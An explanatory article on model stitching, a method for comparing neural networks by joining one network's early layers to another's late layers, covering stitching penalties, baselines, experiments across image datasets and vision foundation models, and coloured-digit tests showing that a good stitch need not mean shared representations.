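# Model stitching between networks trained on unrelated tasks or datasets

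## How two trained networks are joined and what success is taken to show

Model stitching is a method for comparing two trained neural networks. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other with a small connector, then trains only the connector. If the hybrid classifies about as accurately as the network that supplied the late layers, researchers usually conclude that the two networks represent their inputs in much the same way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the connector as a "stitching layer" and called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs". All their networks were trained on photographs. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully joined a network trained on photographs to one trained on recordings of birdsong, which casts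 some doubt on the usual conclusion.

### Layers, activations and the cut

A neural network for classifying images is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the highest-scoring class is the network's answer. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. In a convolutional network, they form a stack of grids called channels. Each channel holds one number for every position in the image, which roughly measures how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, is present there. All the activations at a given depth make up the network's representation of the input at that depth.

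Training sets a network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its layers, by making many small corrections that reduce the error on labelled examples. Freezing a network means making no further corrections. Both networks stay frozen throughout a stitching experiment, so anything they contribute to the hybrid comes from their original training.

Call the network that supplies the early layers the sender, *A*, and the one that supplies the late layers the receiver, *B*. The cut is the depth ℓ at which both are divided. Write $A_{\le \ell}$ for the sender's layers up to the cut, $B_{>\ell}$ for the receiver's layers after it, and *s* for the connector, the stitch. The stitched model is then the composition

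$$B_{>\ell} \circ s \circ A_{\le \ell}$$

which one reads from right to left: an input *x* passes through the sender's early layers, the stitch translates the activations, and the receiver's late layers turn the result into class scores. Terms vary between papers. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, call the two halves a "representation map" and a "task map" and the whole a Frankenstein network, while Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, write "source" where most others write "sender".

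Joining the halves without a stitch does not work. Training does not fix the order of the channels, so the channel that responds to vertical edges may be the 3rd in one network and the 41st in another. Even two networks that differed only in this ordering would be incompatible. When Lenc and Vedaldi passed activations directly from one ImageNet classifier into another, the hybrid's top prediction was wrong more than 99% of the time, which is close to chance for a thousand classes.

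### Why the stitch is small

The standard stitch for convolutional networks is a 1×1 convolution. At each grid position, it computes each of the receiver's channels as a weighted sum of the sender's channels, using the same weights at every position. It can reorder, rescale, mix or drop channels, but it cannot compare one part of the image with another. Because it only forms sums, it also cannot express a rule such as "this pattern, but only if that one is absent" in the way that a stack of layers can. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) add batch normalisation before and after the convolution, which standardises each channel and then applies a learned scale and shift. They note that this makes the stitch easier to train without adding to what it can represent.

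Between two layers of 64 channels, the stitching convolution has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights and 64 offsets, and the two normalisations add 2 × 64 parameters each, for a total of 4,416. A ResNet-18, the network Bansal and colleagues used for most of their small-image experiments, has about eleven million. An unrestricted linear map would need over four billion weights if each channel were a 32×32 grid. However, the convolution's weight count grows with the square of the number of channels, and it reaches some 4.2 million at the deep end of the larger ResNet-50, where there are 2,048 channels. "Small" is therefore better understood as a limit on the kind of function the stitching layer can compute than on its number of weights.

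Bansal and colleagues present the small stitch as a compromise between plugging the halves together directly, which fails for trivial reasons, and retraining everything above the cut, which can succeed for trivial reasons. In their comparison on a very deep network, retraining the upper layers could fail to distinguish a trained lower half from an untrained one. They also considered the linear probe, a single linear classifier applied to the activations. A probe works well only where the classes are linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries in activation space can divide them, and in early layers they mostly are not. The stitch avoids this problem because the receiver's late layers, which are highly nonlinear, process its output.

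### Two ways to fit the stitch

In task-loss training the stitch learns from labelled examples to make the stitched model's final answer correct:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>\ell}(s(A_{\le \ell}(x))),\, y\big)$$

Here *y* is the label of input *x*, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error of the answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the data. Gradients pass back through the frozen receiver, but only the stitch changes. Lenc and Vedaldi trained their stitches this way, as did Bansal and colleagues. In a variant, the receiver's own output scores replace the true labels, so the stitched model learns to imitate the receiver, including its mistakes. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both versions and found very highly correlated results, although *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports cases where the two behave differently.

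Direct matching ignores the answer and fits the stitch so that the sender's activations, once translated, reproduce the receiver's own activations on the same input:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \big\lVert s(A_{\le \ell}(x)) - B_{\le \ell}(x) \big\rVert$$

This formula uses no labels. For a linear stitch, the problem is ordinary least squares, which has a closed-form solution. Balogh and Jelasity computed theirs from only 100 images, each of which supplies one set of equations per grid position. Task-loss training allows any activations that lead the receiver's late layers to the right class, whether or not its early layers would ever produce them, while direct matching tries to reproduce the activations that the receiver does produce, including features that may not matter to the answer. Direct matching also needs inputs that both networks can process meaningfully, and it is not obvious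 what those would be for a photograph classifier and a birdsong classifier.

### Baseline and stitching penalty

A stitched model's accuracy is usually judged against that of the unstitched receiver. The stitching penalty is the stitched model's error minus the unstitched receiver's error. In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments, AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, got 43% of ImageNet's validation images wrong on its first answer. Replacing all five of those layers with the corresponding layers of another ImageNet classifier, plus a stitch, raised the error to 50%, a penalty of seven percentage points. Replacing only the first layer left the error at 43%, so the penalty was zero. Some papers instead report the ratio of the two accuracies, which for the five-layer join is 0.50 / 0.57, or about 88%.

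A penalty can also be negative. Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower part of a network trained on 25,000 images into a receiver trained on 10,000, and the hybrid did better than the receiver alone. On their definition a penalty of zero or less means that the sender's layers are at least as good as the layers they replace. (The paper prints "non-negative" at this point, evidently a slip of sign.)

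### Three datasets, three cases

A stitching experiment involves up to three datasets: the sender's training data, the receiver's training data, and the stitch data, meaning the inputs and labels used to train the stitch and score the stitched model. Ordinarily all of them come from the same source and need not be distinguished. The distinction matters when the two networks were trained on different tasks or datasets, and these experiments fall into three cases according to how far the datasets diverge.

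| Case | Sender's data | Receiver's data | Stitch data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | small photographs, ten classes | the same | the same |
| Related image datasets | photographs of places | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs |
| Same labels, different cues | digits on coloured backgrounds, labelled by colour | digits on coloured backgrounds, labelled by digit | digits whose background colour always matches the digit |
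| Nothing shared | plain patches of colour | greyscale digits | plain patches of colour |

Stitching experiments have used related image datasets from the start. Lenc and Vedaldi took senders trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, and fitted them to AlexNet using ImageNet images. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched between networks trained on ImageNet and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The labels differ, but both networks in each pair learned from natural photographs, so it would not be very surprising if edges and textures were useful to both.

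Smith and colleagues built the other two cases to test the method. A cue is the property of the input that a network uses to decide. Using coloured digits, they trained one network whose only useful cue was background colour and another whose only useful cue was the shape of the digit. In the first of these cases, the stitch is trained only on images where colour and digit always agree, so both networks give the right label, but for different reasons. In the last case, the stitch is trained only on patches of colour, so the receiver, which was trained only on digits, gets no information about digits. The labels on the patches must then be assigned arbitrarily to the receiver's outputs, so the output that used to mean "seven" now stands for one of the colours.

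When the datasets differ, the baseline can be the unstitched receiver's accuracy on its own task or on the stitch data, and the two may be far apart. The ImageNet classifier used by Smith and colleagues has the correct class among its five best guesses for 92.86% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 16.4% of versions altered so that local texture no longer predicts the class. A stitched model scored on the altered images could beat the lower figure and still be a poor classifier, so Smith and colleagues used the higher figure as the baseline for most of their experiments on large networks. Whether two networks "can be stitched" depends on this choice, and papers do not always make it the same way.

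### From a working join to a shared representation

The argument that leads from a low stitching penalty to similar networks runs as follows:

1. The stitch is too weak to compute anything of substance. It can only re-express the activations that it receives.
2. So if the stitched model does as well as the receiver, the sender's activations must already have held whatever the receiver's late layers need.
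3. The receiver's own early layers supply the same thing. The two networks therefore represent their inputs alike.

Researchers usually test whether the stitch is too weak to solve the task by itself by running a control with an untrained sender. If the stitch could solve the task alone, it would also do so from random layers. Bansal and colleagues ran this test and found that the penalty was high at deep cuts but low at early ones, so a successful join a layer or two into the network is weak evidence of anything. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, saw the same pattern across sixteen small ResNets. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes using the random sender to measure how much unwanted learning the stitch does.

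For the step from a working join to what the sender held, there is now a proof under stated conditions. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, write $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ for the activations of sender and receiver at the cut and *Y* for the label. Suppose that the receiver's late layers make the best possible use of $Z_B$, and that the stitch may be any function at all. Then a stitch that matches the receiver's loss exists if and only if

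$$I(Z_B; Y \mid Z_A) = 0$$

that is, if and only if $Z_B$ carries no information about the label beyond what $Z_A$ already carries. The underlying reason is simple: a deterministic function of the sender's activations cannot add information about the label that those activations lack. The result runs in one direction only, from sender to receiver. A layer's input can always stand in for its output, since the layer itself is the stitch, but the output often cannot stand in for the input. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a good stitch each way before they call two representations functionally similar.

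Functional similarity, in this sense, is the degree to which two representations support the same outputs on the task defined by the stitch data. The last step of the argument depends on a broader notion, informational similarity, which is the degree to which two representations carry the same information about the input. Lenc and Vedaldi treated the two as nearly the same. They asked whether different networks "capture the same visual information or not", and took a hybrid that performed as well as the original as a sign that they do. Hernandez and colleagues stated explicitly that representations that can serve similar purposes must, in some sense, encode similar information, a claim that Smith and colleagues dispute.

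Bansal and colleagues drew the broadest conclusion, by comparing two scenarios for training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network learns its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, and better networks learn better versions of them. Their experiments favoured the second scenario. Networks trained from different random starting weights could be stitched together at every depth with a penalty of at most about three percentage points, and networks that had learned their features without labels could be stitched into a conventionally trained one with a penalty of at most about five. They argue that this result was not inevitable, because two networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations would fail the test.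 As they state it, the Anna Karenina scenario also covers networks trained on different tasks, and it predicts that the layers of one network should fit into another without much loss.

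## Stitching between networks trained on related image datasets

When both networks are trained on photographs, there is a more modest reason than the Anna Karenina scenario to expect them to stitch well, at least at early cuts. The first layer of a convolutional network trained on natural images nearly always learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a particular width and angle, and blobs of colour. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) point out that these features appear across datasets and training objectives, even when training uses no labels, and that researchers who get anything else tend to suspect a bug. They call such features general. The last layer is specific because each of its outputs stands for one class of one dataset, so the features must change from general to specific somewhere in between.

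This suggests one reason why stitching networks trained on different tasks can work. If the sender's layers up to the cut compute only general features, their output keeps the edges, colours and textures that the receiver's late layers can use to identify its classes, and the stitch only has to put these into the receiver's order and scale. If so, the penalty should be close to zero at early cuts and grow with depth, and it should grow faster the less the two datasets have in common. The simplest test is to use data from the receiver's task for the stitch, so that the penalty measures how well the borrowed layers replace layers trained for that task.

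### From scene photographs to ImageNet

Lenc and Vedaldi compared three senders for the same receiver, AlexNet, with one sender trained on ImageNet, one on Places and one on a mixture of the two. They trained a stitch at each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, using ImageNet images and labels, and measured the hybrid's top-1 error on the ImageNet validation set. AlexNet alone has an error of 43%.

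| Cut after convolutional layer | Error, ImageNet sender | Error, mixed sender | Error, Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

With the Places sender, accuracy does not fall at the first layer, but it falls by four percentage points at the second and 22 at the fifth. Only part of this drop comes from the change of dataset. The senders are similar in structure to AlexNet but not identical, and even the ImageNet sender, which learned the receiver's own task, loses seven points at the fifth layer. The remaining 15 points are a rough estimate of the loss from training on scenes instead of objects. Adding ImageNet images to the sender's training recovers 13 of those points.

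Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic image codes and that the fifth is more task-specific. They also noted that even the worst hybrid classifies 35% of the images correctly, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. The evidence is stronger for the fifth layer than for the first two. Bansal and colleagues found that even an untrained sender passes at early cuts, so a penalty of zero after one layer does not show that the Places network had learned anything useful there. None of Lenc and Vedaldi's three senders was untrained, so their results cannot distinguish general features from features that have not yet discarded much of the image.

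### Layers moved between two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski and colleagues measured the generality of each layer with a method close to stitching. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two sets of 500, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. They then copied the first *n* layers of the network trained on set A, froze them, and trained newly initialised layers on top of them, using set B. Unlike stitching, this procedure involves no stitch and no trained receiver, so the upper layers can learn whatever suits the copied ones.

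A network trained on set B from the start classified 62.5% of validation images correctly. Networks that reused one or two layers from A did almost exactly as well. Reusing three layers lowered accuracy slightly, and reusing four to seven lowered it more. So far this agrees with Lenc and Vedaldi, who also found two generic layers followed by a gradual loss of accuracy.

As a control, Yosinski and colleagues repeated the procedure with the lower layers of B's own network. The original upper layers show that a good solution exists on top of these frozen layers, but the retrained upper layers unexpectedly performed worse when the cut fell in the middle of the network, particularly after layers 4 and 5. Performance was nearly back to normal at layers 6 and 7. They attribute the dip to co-adaptation, in which neurons in neighbouring layers adjust to one another during joint training in ways that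 the upper layers cannot relearn alone. Comparing this control with the transfer from the other task, they found that most of the performance loss at layers 3 to 5 came from broken co-adaptation, while most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 came from features specific to the other task.

A receiver's late layers keep their trained weights, so they don't have to relearn anything, but they co-adapted with the receiver's own early layers, and the stitch has to supply activations in a form they can use. A stitching penalty at a middle cut therefore does not by itself show that the sender has lost the relevant information. The information may be present in a form that a small stitch cannot convert, or the stitch's training may fail to find the right conversion.

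Yosinski and colleagues also varied how similar the two tasks were. Splitting ImageNet's classes at random leaves the tasks quite similar. Each half receives six or seven of the 13 kinds of cat, for example, so both networks learn features that help with cats. To make the halves as different as possible, the researchers put 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 classes of natural things in the other. Features transferred less well between these halves, as the account of general features predicts. Even features from a distant task could still do better than random, untrained ones, which partly supplies the control missing from the Places experiment.

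### Coarser labels, no labels and fewer images

Bansal and colleagues kept the images the same and varied what the sender learned from them. Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and stitched one ResNet-18 to another. One sender learned only to tell animals from objects. Others trained on the ten classes with 10%, 50% or all of the labels replaced by random ones. The receiver was an ordinary ten-class network, and the stitch data were unmodified CIFAR-10.

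With one exception, the first half of each weakly trained network worked as well in the receiver as the receiver's own layers, and differences in training appeared only at later cuts. The animal/object sender gave the more informative result. Its training did not reward keeping cats apart from dogs, yet its first half kept them distinct enough for the receiver's late layers to separate them. The exception was the sender trained on entirely random labels, which shows that the architecture and the images are not enough for a good join through the whole first half of the network. These comparisons mean little at the earliest cuts, where an untrained sender also passes.

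On the same images, Bansal and colleagues also stitched a supervised network, in both directions, with one trained by SimCLR, a self-supervised method that uses no labels. The penalty was at most about three percentage points, in the same range as the penalty between two supervised networks with different starting weights.

In the last group of experiments, the senders were trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 images, and each was joined to a receiver trained on 10,000. All three did about equally well at the first few cuts. In the middle layers, the senders trained on fewer images fell behind quickly, which Bansal and colleagues take to mean that some layers need more examples than others. They tested this by freezing the first three and last three layers of a network trained on only 5,000 images and training the rest on the full dataset. The result came within two or three points of a network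 trained entirely on the full dataset. This is consistent with the idea that the earliest features are general, meaning that almost any reasonable sample of photographs produces them. However, all of these senders learned from the same kind of picture as the receiver, so the experiments show more about changes of label than about changes of data.

### ImageNet to celebrity faces

Csiszárik and colleagues stitched networks trained on less similar datasets. The sender was an Inception V1, a convolutional network with nine main blocks, trained on ImageNet. The receiver was another Inception V1 trained on CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Accuracy on CelebA is the average over the 40 attributes. As a control, they also stitched together two CelebA networks with different starting weights. They fitted a linear stitch after each block,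 once by direct matching and once by task-loss training, and reported each stitched model's accuracy as a percentage of the receiver's own accuracy.

The receiver answers 91.86% of the attribute questions correctly. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most attributes are unbalanced. A rule that ignores the photograph and always gives the more common answer is right 80.5% of the time, which is 87.63% of the receiver's accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues warn their readers to keep this in mind. A stitch could probably get close to that score while ignoring the sender: with all its weights at zero and only its offsets left, it would pass the receiver the same activations for every face. The informative part of the scale therefore runs from 87.63% to 100%, and one can express a relative accuracy *r* as the share of that range which the stitched model keeps:

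$$\text{share kept} = \frac{r - 87.63}{100 - 87.63}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the results of task-loss training with the ImageNet sender.

| Cut after block | CelebA sender, task loss | ImageNet sender, direct matching | ImageNet sender, task loss | Share of the margin over the majority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 99.88% | 97.72% | 99.77% | 98% |
| 3b | 99.86% | 95.90% | 99.62% | 97% |
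| 4a | 99.85% | 97.73% | 99.41% | 95% |
| 4b | 99.84% | 96.74% | 99.22% | 94% |
| 4c | 99.87% | 95.27% | 98.88% | 91% |
| 4d | 99.91% | 93.45% | 98.42% | 87% |
| 4e | 100.01% | 94.37% | 98.21% | 86% |
| 5a | 100.07% | 95.75% | 97.49% | 80% |
| 5b | 100.08% | 95.57% | 97.02% | 76% |

Csiszárik and colleagues describe the result at the deepest cut as a relative drop of only 3%, and they find it notable that even the highest layers of the face network can reuse ImageNet features. Measured against the majority score, the stitched network loses about a quarter of what the receiver had learned beyond the base rates. The error rate rises from 8.1% to about 10.9%, which is a third more mistakes. Correcting for the majority score barely changes the success at early cuts or the overall pattern, in which the share kept falls steadily with depth while the CelebA control stays flat. But the face experiment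 now looks much more like the result for Places and ImageNet than like near-perfect reuse at every layer.

Unbalanced classes raise the score of a useless stitch in any dataset, not only in face datasets. Relative accuracy hides this because it suggests a scale that starts at zero. A low penalty means little unless it is reported with the score the stitch would reach if the sender contributed nothing.

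Between two CelebA networks, direct matching kept at least 98.7% of the receiver's accuracy at every cut. With the ImageNet sender, it fell to 93.45% after block 4d, keeping less than half of the margin over the majority score, while task-loss training kept 87% of that margin. So the ImageNet activations contain most of what the face task requires at that depth, but their closest linear match to the receiver's own activations is a poor substitute for them.

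### Vision foundation models

The networks in these older experiments are small by current standards. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether the method still works for four vision foundation models, which are large networks trained once on a very broad collection of images and then reused for many tasks. CLIP learned to match about 400 million web images to their captions. SigLIP 2 also learned from images with text, but with a different objective and some added self-supervised training. DINOv2 learned from about 142 million images with no text or labels, and DINOv3 is its larger-scale successor. All four are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass a list of numbers for each patch, called a token, through a series of layers (24 in DINOv2 and SigLIP 2).

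The data used for stitching in this case belong to neither network. For most of their tests, Mai and colleagues used satellite photographs labelled with 62 types of land use, such as airfield or hospital, with 14,260 images for training and 1,612 for testing. Neither network comes with a classifier for these labels, so they fitted a linear classifier to each network's final activations, which gave accuracies of 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2. Their standard stitch was a two-layer nonlinear network applied to each token separately. It can compute more functions than the linear stitches of the earlier work.

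Both of the usual ways of fitting a stitch had trouble at early cuts. Task-loss training with a DINOv2 sender, a SigLIP 2 receiver and a cut after layer 2 reached 25.1%, about half of what the linear classifier gets from either network by itself. Mai and colleagues suggest that the error signal becomes a poor guide after passing back through some twenty frozen layers to reach the stitch. Direct matching reproduced the receiver's activations at the cut very closely, but small mismatches grew on their way through the frozen layers, and the final activations came out quite different. Their remedy is to match at the end of the network instead of at the cut:

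$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \big\lVert B_{>\ell}(s(A_{\le \ell}(x))) - B_{>\ell}(B_{\le \ell}(x)) \big\rVert^2$$

where $B_{>\ell}$ now ends at the receiver's final activations. This step, which they call final feature matching, uses no labels. Afterwards they continue with task-loss training. The table gives accuracy on the satellite images for stitches trained with and without such a first stage.

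| First stage, before task-loss training | DINOv2 sender, SigLIP 2 receiver (cut at 2 / 14 / 22) | SigLIP 2 sender, DINOv2 receiver (cut at 2 / 14 / 22) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 / 62.3 / 68.6% | 38.7 / 64.4 / 70.1% |
| Direct matching | 33.1 / 67.3 / 70.3% | 35.8 / 69.4 / 72.1% |
| Final feature matching | 51.7 / 68.0 / 71.8% | 53.8 / 69.6 / 72.2% |

At the earliest cut, how the stitch is trained makes a difference of up to 27 points, even with the same two networks and the same stitch. Someone who tried only task-loss training might have concluded that the early layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 are incompatible. But a stitch can fail because of poor optimisation, which can also cause the penalty in the middle of Yosinski's networks.

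One stitched model scored 72.2%, nearly 19 points above the better of its two parents. Mai and colleagues recognised that a trainable stitch can adapt a network to satellite images even without a second network, so they inserted the same stitch into each network joined to itself. At layer 22 this self-stitch reached 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP 2. About 16 of the 19 points therefore come from adding a trainable stitch, and joining two different networks adds the other 2.3 points, or about 37 of the 1,612 test images. The 16-point gain also shows that the stitch does a good deal more than translate, which weakens the premise that it can only re-express what it receives. Replacing it with a linear layer lowered accuracy by at most four points from layer 6 upwards, but with a DINOv2 sender at layer 2 accuracy fell from 51.7% to 26.1%.

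Mai and colleagues report gains of between 0.7 and 5.5 points over self-stitching on three classification datasets, and smaller gains when the task is to label every pixel of a scene. These figures are for the better of the two stitching directions. On photographs of aircraft at layer 22, a DINOv2 sender with a SigLIP 2 receiver scored 92.4%, while the reverse scored 91.0%, just under the 91.2% of DINOv2 stitched to itself. Some results for the satellite images at layers 6 and 10 also differ by two to four points between the paper's tables, which is as large as many of the gains. The safest reading is that these very different networks can be joined with little or no loss of accuracy, and that the improvement over the better of the two is real in several cases but small.

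Every join worked better at deep cuts than at shallow ones, which seems at first to contradict the account of general early features. Mai and colleagues suggest that early layers may hold features peculiar to each model's pretraining, while deep layers hold more transferable ones. However, the low scores at shallow cuts are more likely to come from the difficulty of adapting a network to satellite images through a stitch near its input than from a mismatch between early layers. In the study's own baseline, DINOv2 stitched to itself at layer 6 reached only 41.5%, below the 46.7% of the plain linear classifier, even though a network cannot be incompatible with itself. Joins between the two models at that layer did better than either self-stitch.

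CLIP was the main exception to the general success, but only as the sender. At layer 22, a DINOv2 receiver reached 64.0% with a CLIP sender, against 69.9% for DINOv2 stitched to itself, and a SigLIP 2 receiver reached 62.9%, against 68.9%. With the roles reversed, both stitches reached 71.9%, far above the 60.7% for CLIP stitched to itself. Mai and colleagues infer that a weak sender loses information that a strong receiver cannot restore, while a weak receiver can make good use of a strong sender's activations. This is expected from Almudévar and Ortega's result, since a stitch cannot add information about the label. The figures also indicate that CLIP lost some of the information the task required after layer 14, because at that layer a CLIP sender with either receiver still did better than both networks' self-stitches.

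Another test gives the most direct support for a real correspondence between the models. Mai and colleagues trained the stitch by final feature matching on 1.1 million general images, with no satellite photographs, and then fitted only a linear classifier for the task. Its accuracy on satellite images was within a point of that of a stitch trained on satellite photographs, and on a set of moth and butterfly species it was equal or slightly better. They take this as evidence that the stitch captures an alignment between the two models' activations that does not depend on a single task. However, they tested only the cut at layer 22, which leaves very little of the receiver above the stitch.

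Stitching can also save computation. Some language models that accept images run CLIP and DINOv2 side by side, which takes twice as much computation as running one. When Mai and colleagues let the two share their first 14 layers, the extra computation fell from 100% to 39%, and the system kept on average 84% of the improvement from adding the second model. Sharing 22 layers cut the extra computation to 4.3% and kept on average 45% of the improvement, with the five individual scores ranging from 12% to 83%.

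### Whether the receiver uses the information in the same way

These joins all support the same limited conclusion about the sender. A network trained on scenes, on animals against objects, on unlabelled pictures or on captions retains information that another network's late layers can use, most of it at early cuts and less at later ones. General features explain this well. Both networks need edges, colours and textures, and it is enough that neither has lost them, even if the two have not converged on one representation of the visual world.

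Lenc and Vedaldi, like Bansal and colleagues, went further and inferred that the two networks' internal representations are essentially alike. The gains that Mai and colleagues observed count against this inference. As they point out, a stitch that reproduced the receiver's own activations exactly would only match the accuracy of the receiver stitched to itself. On the satellite images, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 improved on self-stitching in both directions. The Anna Karenina scenario might suggest that the better network has a better version of the same representation, but that can't explain gains in both directions, because each network would have to be better than the other.

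The hybrids' individual answers support this. Mai and colleagues took the satellite images that exactly one of the two self-stitched models got right, and counted how often the hybrid matched each model in being right or wrong. With SigLIP 2 as sender, the hybrid matched SigLIP 2 on 202 images and DINOv2 on 111. With DINOv2 as sender, it matched DINOv2 on 188 and SigLIP 2 on 125. The hybrid tended to inherit the sender's successes and mistakes, so the receiver's late layers were evidently not getting an equivalent of their usual input. On the moths and butterflies, where DINOv2 was the stronger model, the hybrids matched DINOv2 more often whichever role it had.

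There is also evidence that a receiver's late layers can work with activations quite unlike those they were trained on. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, starting from a stitch that changed nothing, and then trained the stitch to keep the network's accuracy while making its activations as different as possible from the originals. They measured the difference by centred kernel alignment, a score between 0 and 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. The score dropped below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged, whereas the average score after stitching between ResNets trained from different starting weights was 0.92. Hernandez and colleagues found that stitches between small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when the sender's layer came much later in its network than the receiver's layer. They hypothesise that such stitches find a representation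 that differs from the one the receiving layer was trained on but gives similar results.

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) explains why a successful stitch need not mean that two networks perform a task in the same way. The receiver's own activations vary widely between inputs, but the stitch may ignore most of that variation, because it only has to produce a small set of activations that suffice for the behaviour being scored. Experiments on related photographs are poorly suited to detecting differences in how networks perform a task, because the properties of a photograph tend to occur together. A stitched network that recognises cows by the grass behind them will score nearly as well on ordinary pictures as one that recognises them by their shape.

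## Stitching between networks that reach the same labels from different cues

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network learns a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change, because the rule relies on a property that only happened to accompany the right answer. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the example of classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them in unexpected places such as a beach.

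They also trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, position and the number of white pixels), and researchers cannot tell which one a network has learned by testing it on pictures from the same source. Stitching has the same weakness, since researchers normally test a stitched model on data like the networks' training data. If two networks rely on different cues that agree on every image in the stitch data, accuracy may not reveal the difference. Smith and colleagues built such pairs on purpose, so they knew in advance which cue each network used.

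### Colour and shape in coloured digits

Four datasets were made from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, by turning the digits white and colouring the backgrounds.

| Dataset | Image | Label | Useful cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | a digit on a background whose colour always goes with that digit | the digit, and equally the colour | shape or colour |
| Digit | a digit on a background of random colour | the digit | shape |
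| Colour | a digit on a background of random colour | the colour | colour |
| Colour-Only | a plain patch of colour | the colour | colour |

The ten background colours vary by up to 10% from image to image, so a network cannot just memorise exact values. A network trained on Colour sees digits and might represent their shapes, although this never helps it classify, while a network trained on Colour-Only has never seen a shape.

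Smith and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on each dataset and named each network after its data. They then stitched the senders into the Digit network at five cuts, before each of the four residual blocks and before the final linear classifier. They used the same form of stitch as Bansal and colleagues and trained it with the labels of the Correlated images. This mimics the situation of a researcher who has only the Correlated data and wants to compare several networks that solve it.

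On the Correlated images, the Digit network alone is 97.8% accurate, averaged over five training runs. The Colour, Colour-Only and Correlated senders each raise this to 99.9% when the cut is before the first block. The stitched models also beat the unstitched receiver at the other four cuts, though the smallest gain for the best of the Digit networks was only from 98.5% to 98.6%. The stitching penalty is therefore negative at all five cuts, which is usually taken to mean that the early layers of a network that ignores shape serve a receiver that ignores colour at least as well as the receiver's own early layers.

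Results with other architectures were similar but less uniform. With VGG19, an older and larger convolutional network, most joins matched or improved on the baseline. In a much smaller LeNet-type network, joins from a sender trained on colour scored about 11 points below the 88.2% baseline at the two early cuts and more than nine points above it at the two later ones.

These results are consistent with the theory of stitching. On the Correlated images, colour alone determines the label and so does shape, so the activations of a network that classifies perfectly by colour contain all the information about the label. This condition holds in both directions, and Almudévar and Ortega prove that it guarantees a perfect stitch. They count the two networks as functionally similar with respect to that label, and they note that functionally similar networks may discard different task-irrelevant information.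 A good stitch can therefore still be taken as evidence of functional similarity, but the experiment shows that it does not imply informational similarity, as Lenc and Vedaldi, and Hernandez and colleagues, more or less assumed it did.

Smith and colleagues wanted each network to score over 98% on the Correlated images, so that it could in principle have come from training on those images directly. The Colour network meets this condition and the Digit network nearly does. The Colour-Only network scores only 68.6%, which weakens the design, presumably because white strokes on the coloured background are unlike anything it was trained on. The Colour network is therefore better than the Colour-Only network for comparing two solutions to one task that differ only in their cue.

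### Whether the unused cue leaks through the sender

Smith and colleagues raise the objection that the Colour network may still pass on the digit's shape. Every Correlated image contains a digit as well as a colour. The Colour network did not need the digit's shape for its task, but training may not have removed it, particularly at the first cut, which comes after a single convolution and a pooling step. Such a leak is realistic, since the early layers of Bansal and colleagues' animal/object sender still kept cats apart from dogs. The Digit receiver may therefore be getting the shape information it was trained to use, in which case the join would succeed because the two networks do share information.

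To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed digits from the sender's side. They used the Colour-Only network as the sender, a network trained only on greyscale MNIST digits as the receiver, and the plain colour patches as the stitch data. The patches contain no shapes, so no shape information could leak. The receiver alone scored 99.0% on its own digits, and the stitched model scored 100% on the patches at every cut.

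This answers the objection, but an appendix shows a weakness in the experiment. Smith and colleagues ran the untrained-sender control with one greyscale-digit receiver and the same patches, and the untrained sender also reached 100% at every cut, as did the digit network when stitched to itself. Ten plain colours are so easy to separate that even random filters keep them apart. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of untrained ResNet-18 networks, the probes classified the colour of a patch without error at every depth, whereas their accuracy on greyscale digits fell from about 98% in the early blocks to 83% just before the final classifier.

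The Colour-Only result shows that the late layers of a digit classifier can sort inputs into ten classes without receiving any information about digits. It is not evidence that training on colour produced a representation suited to a digit network, because an untrained network suits it equally well. The baseline is generous, since 99.0% on handwritten digits is harder to achieve than 100% on ten colours.

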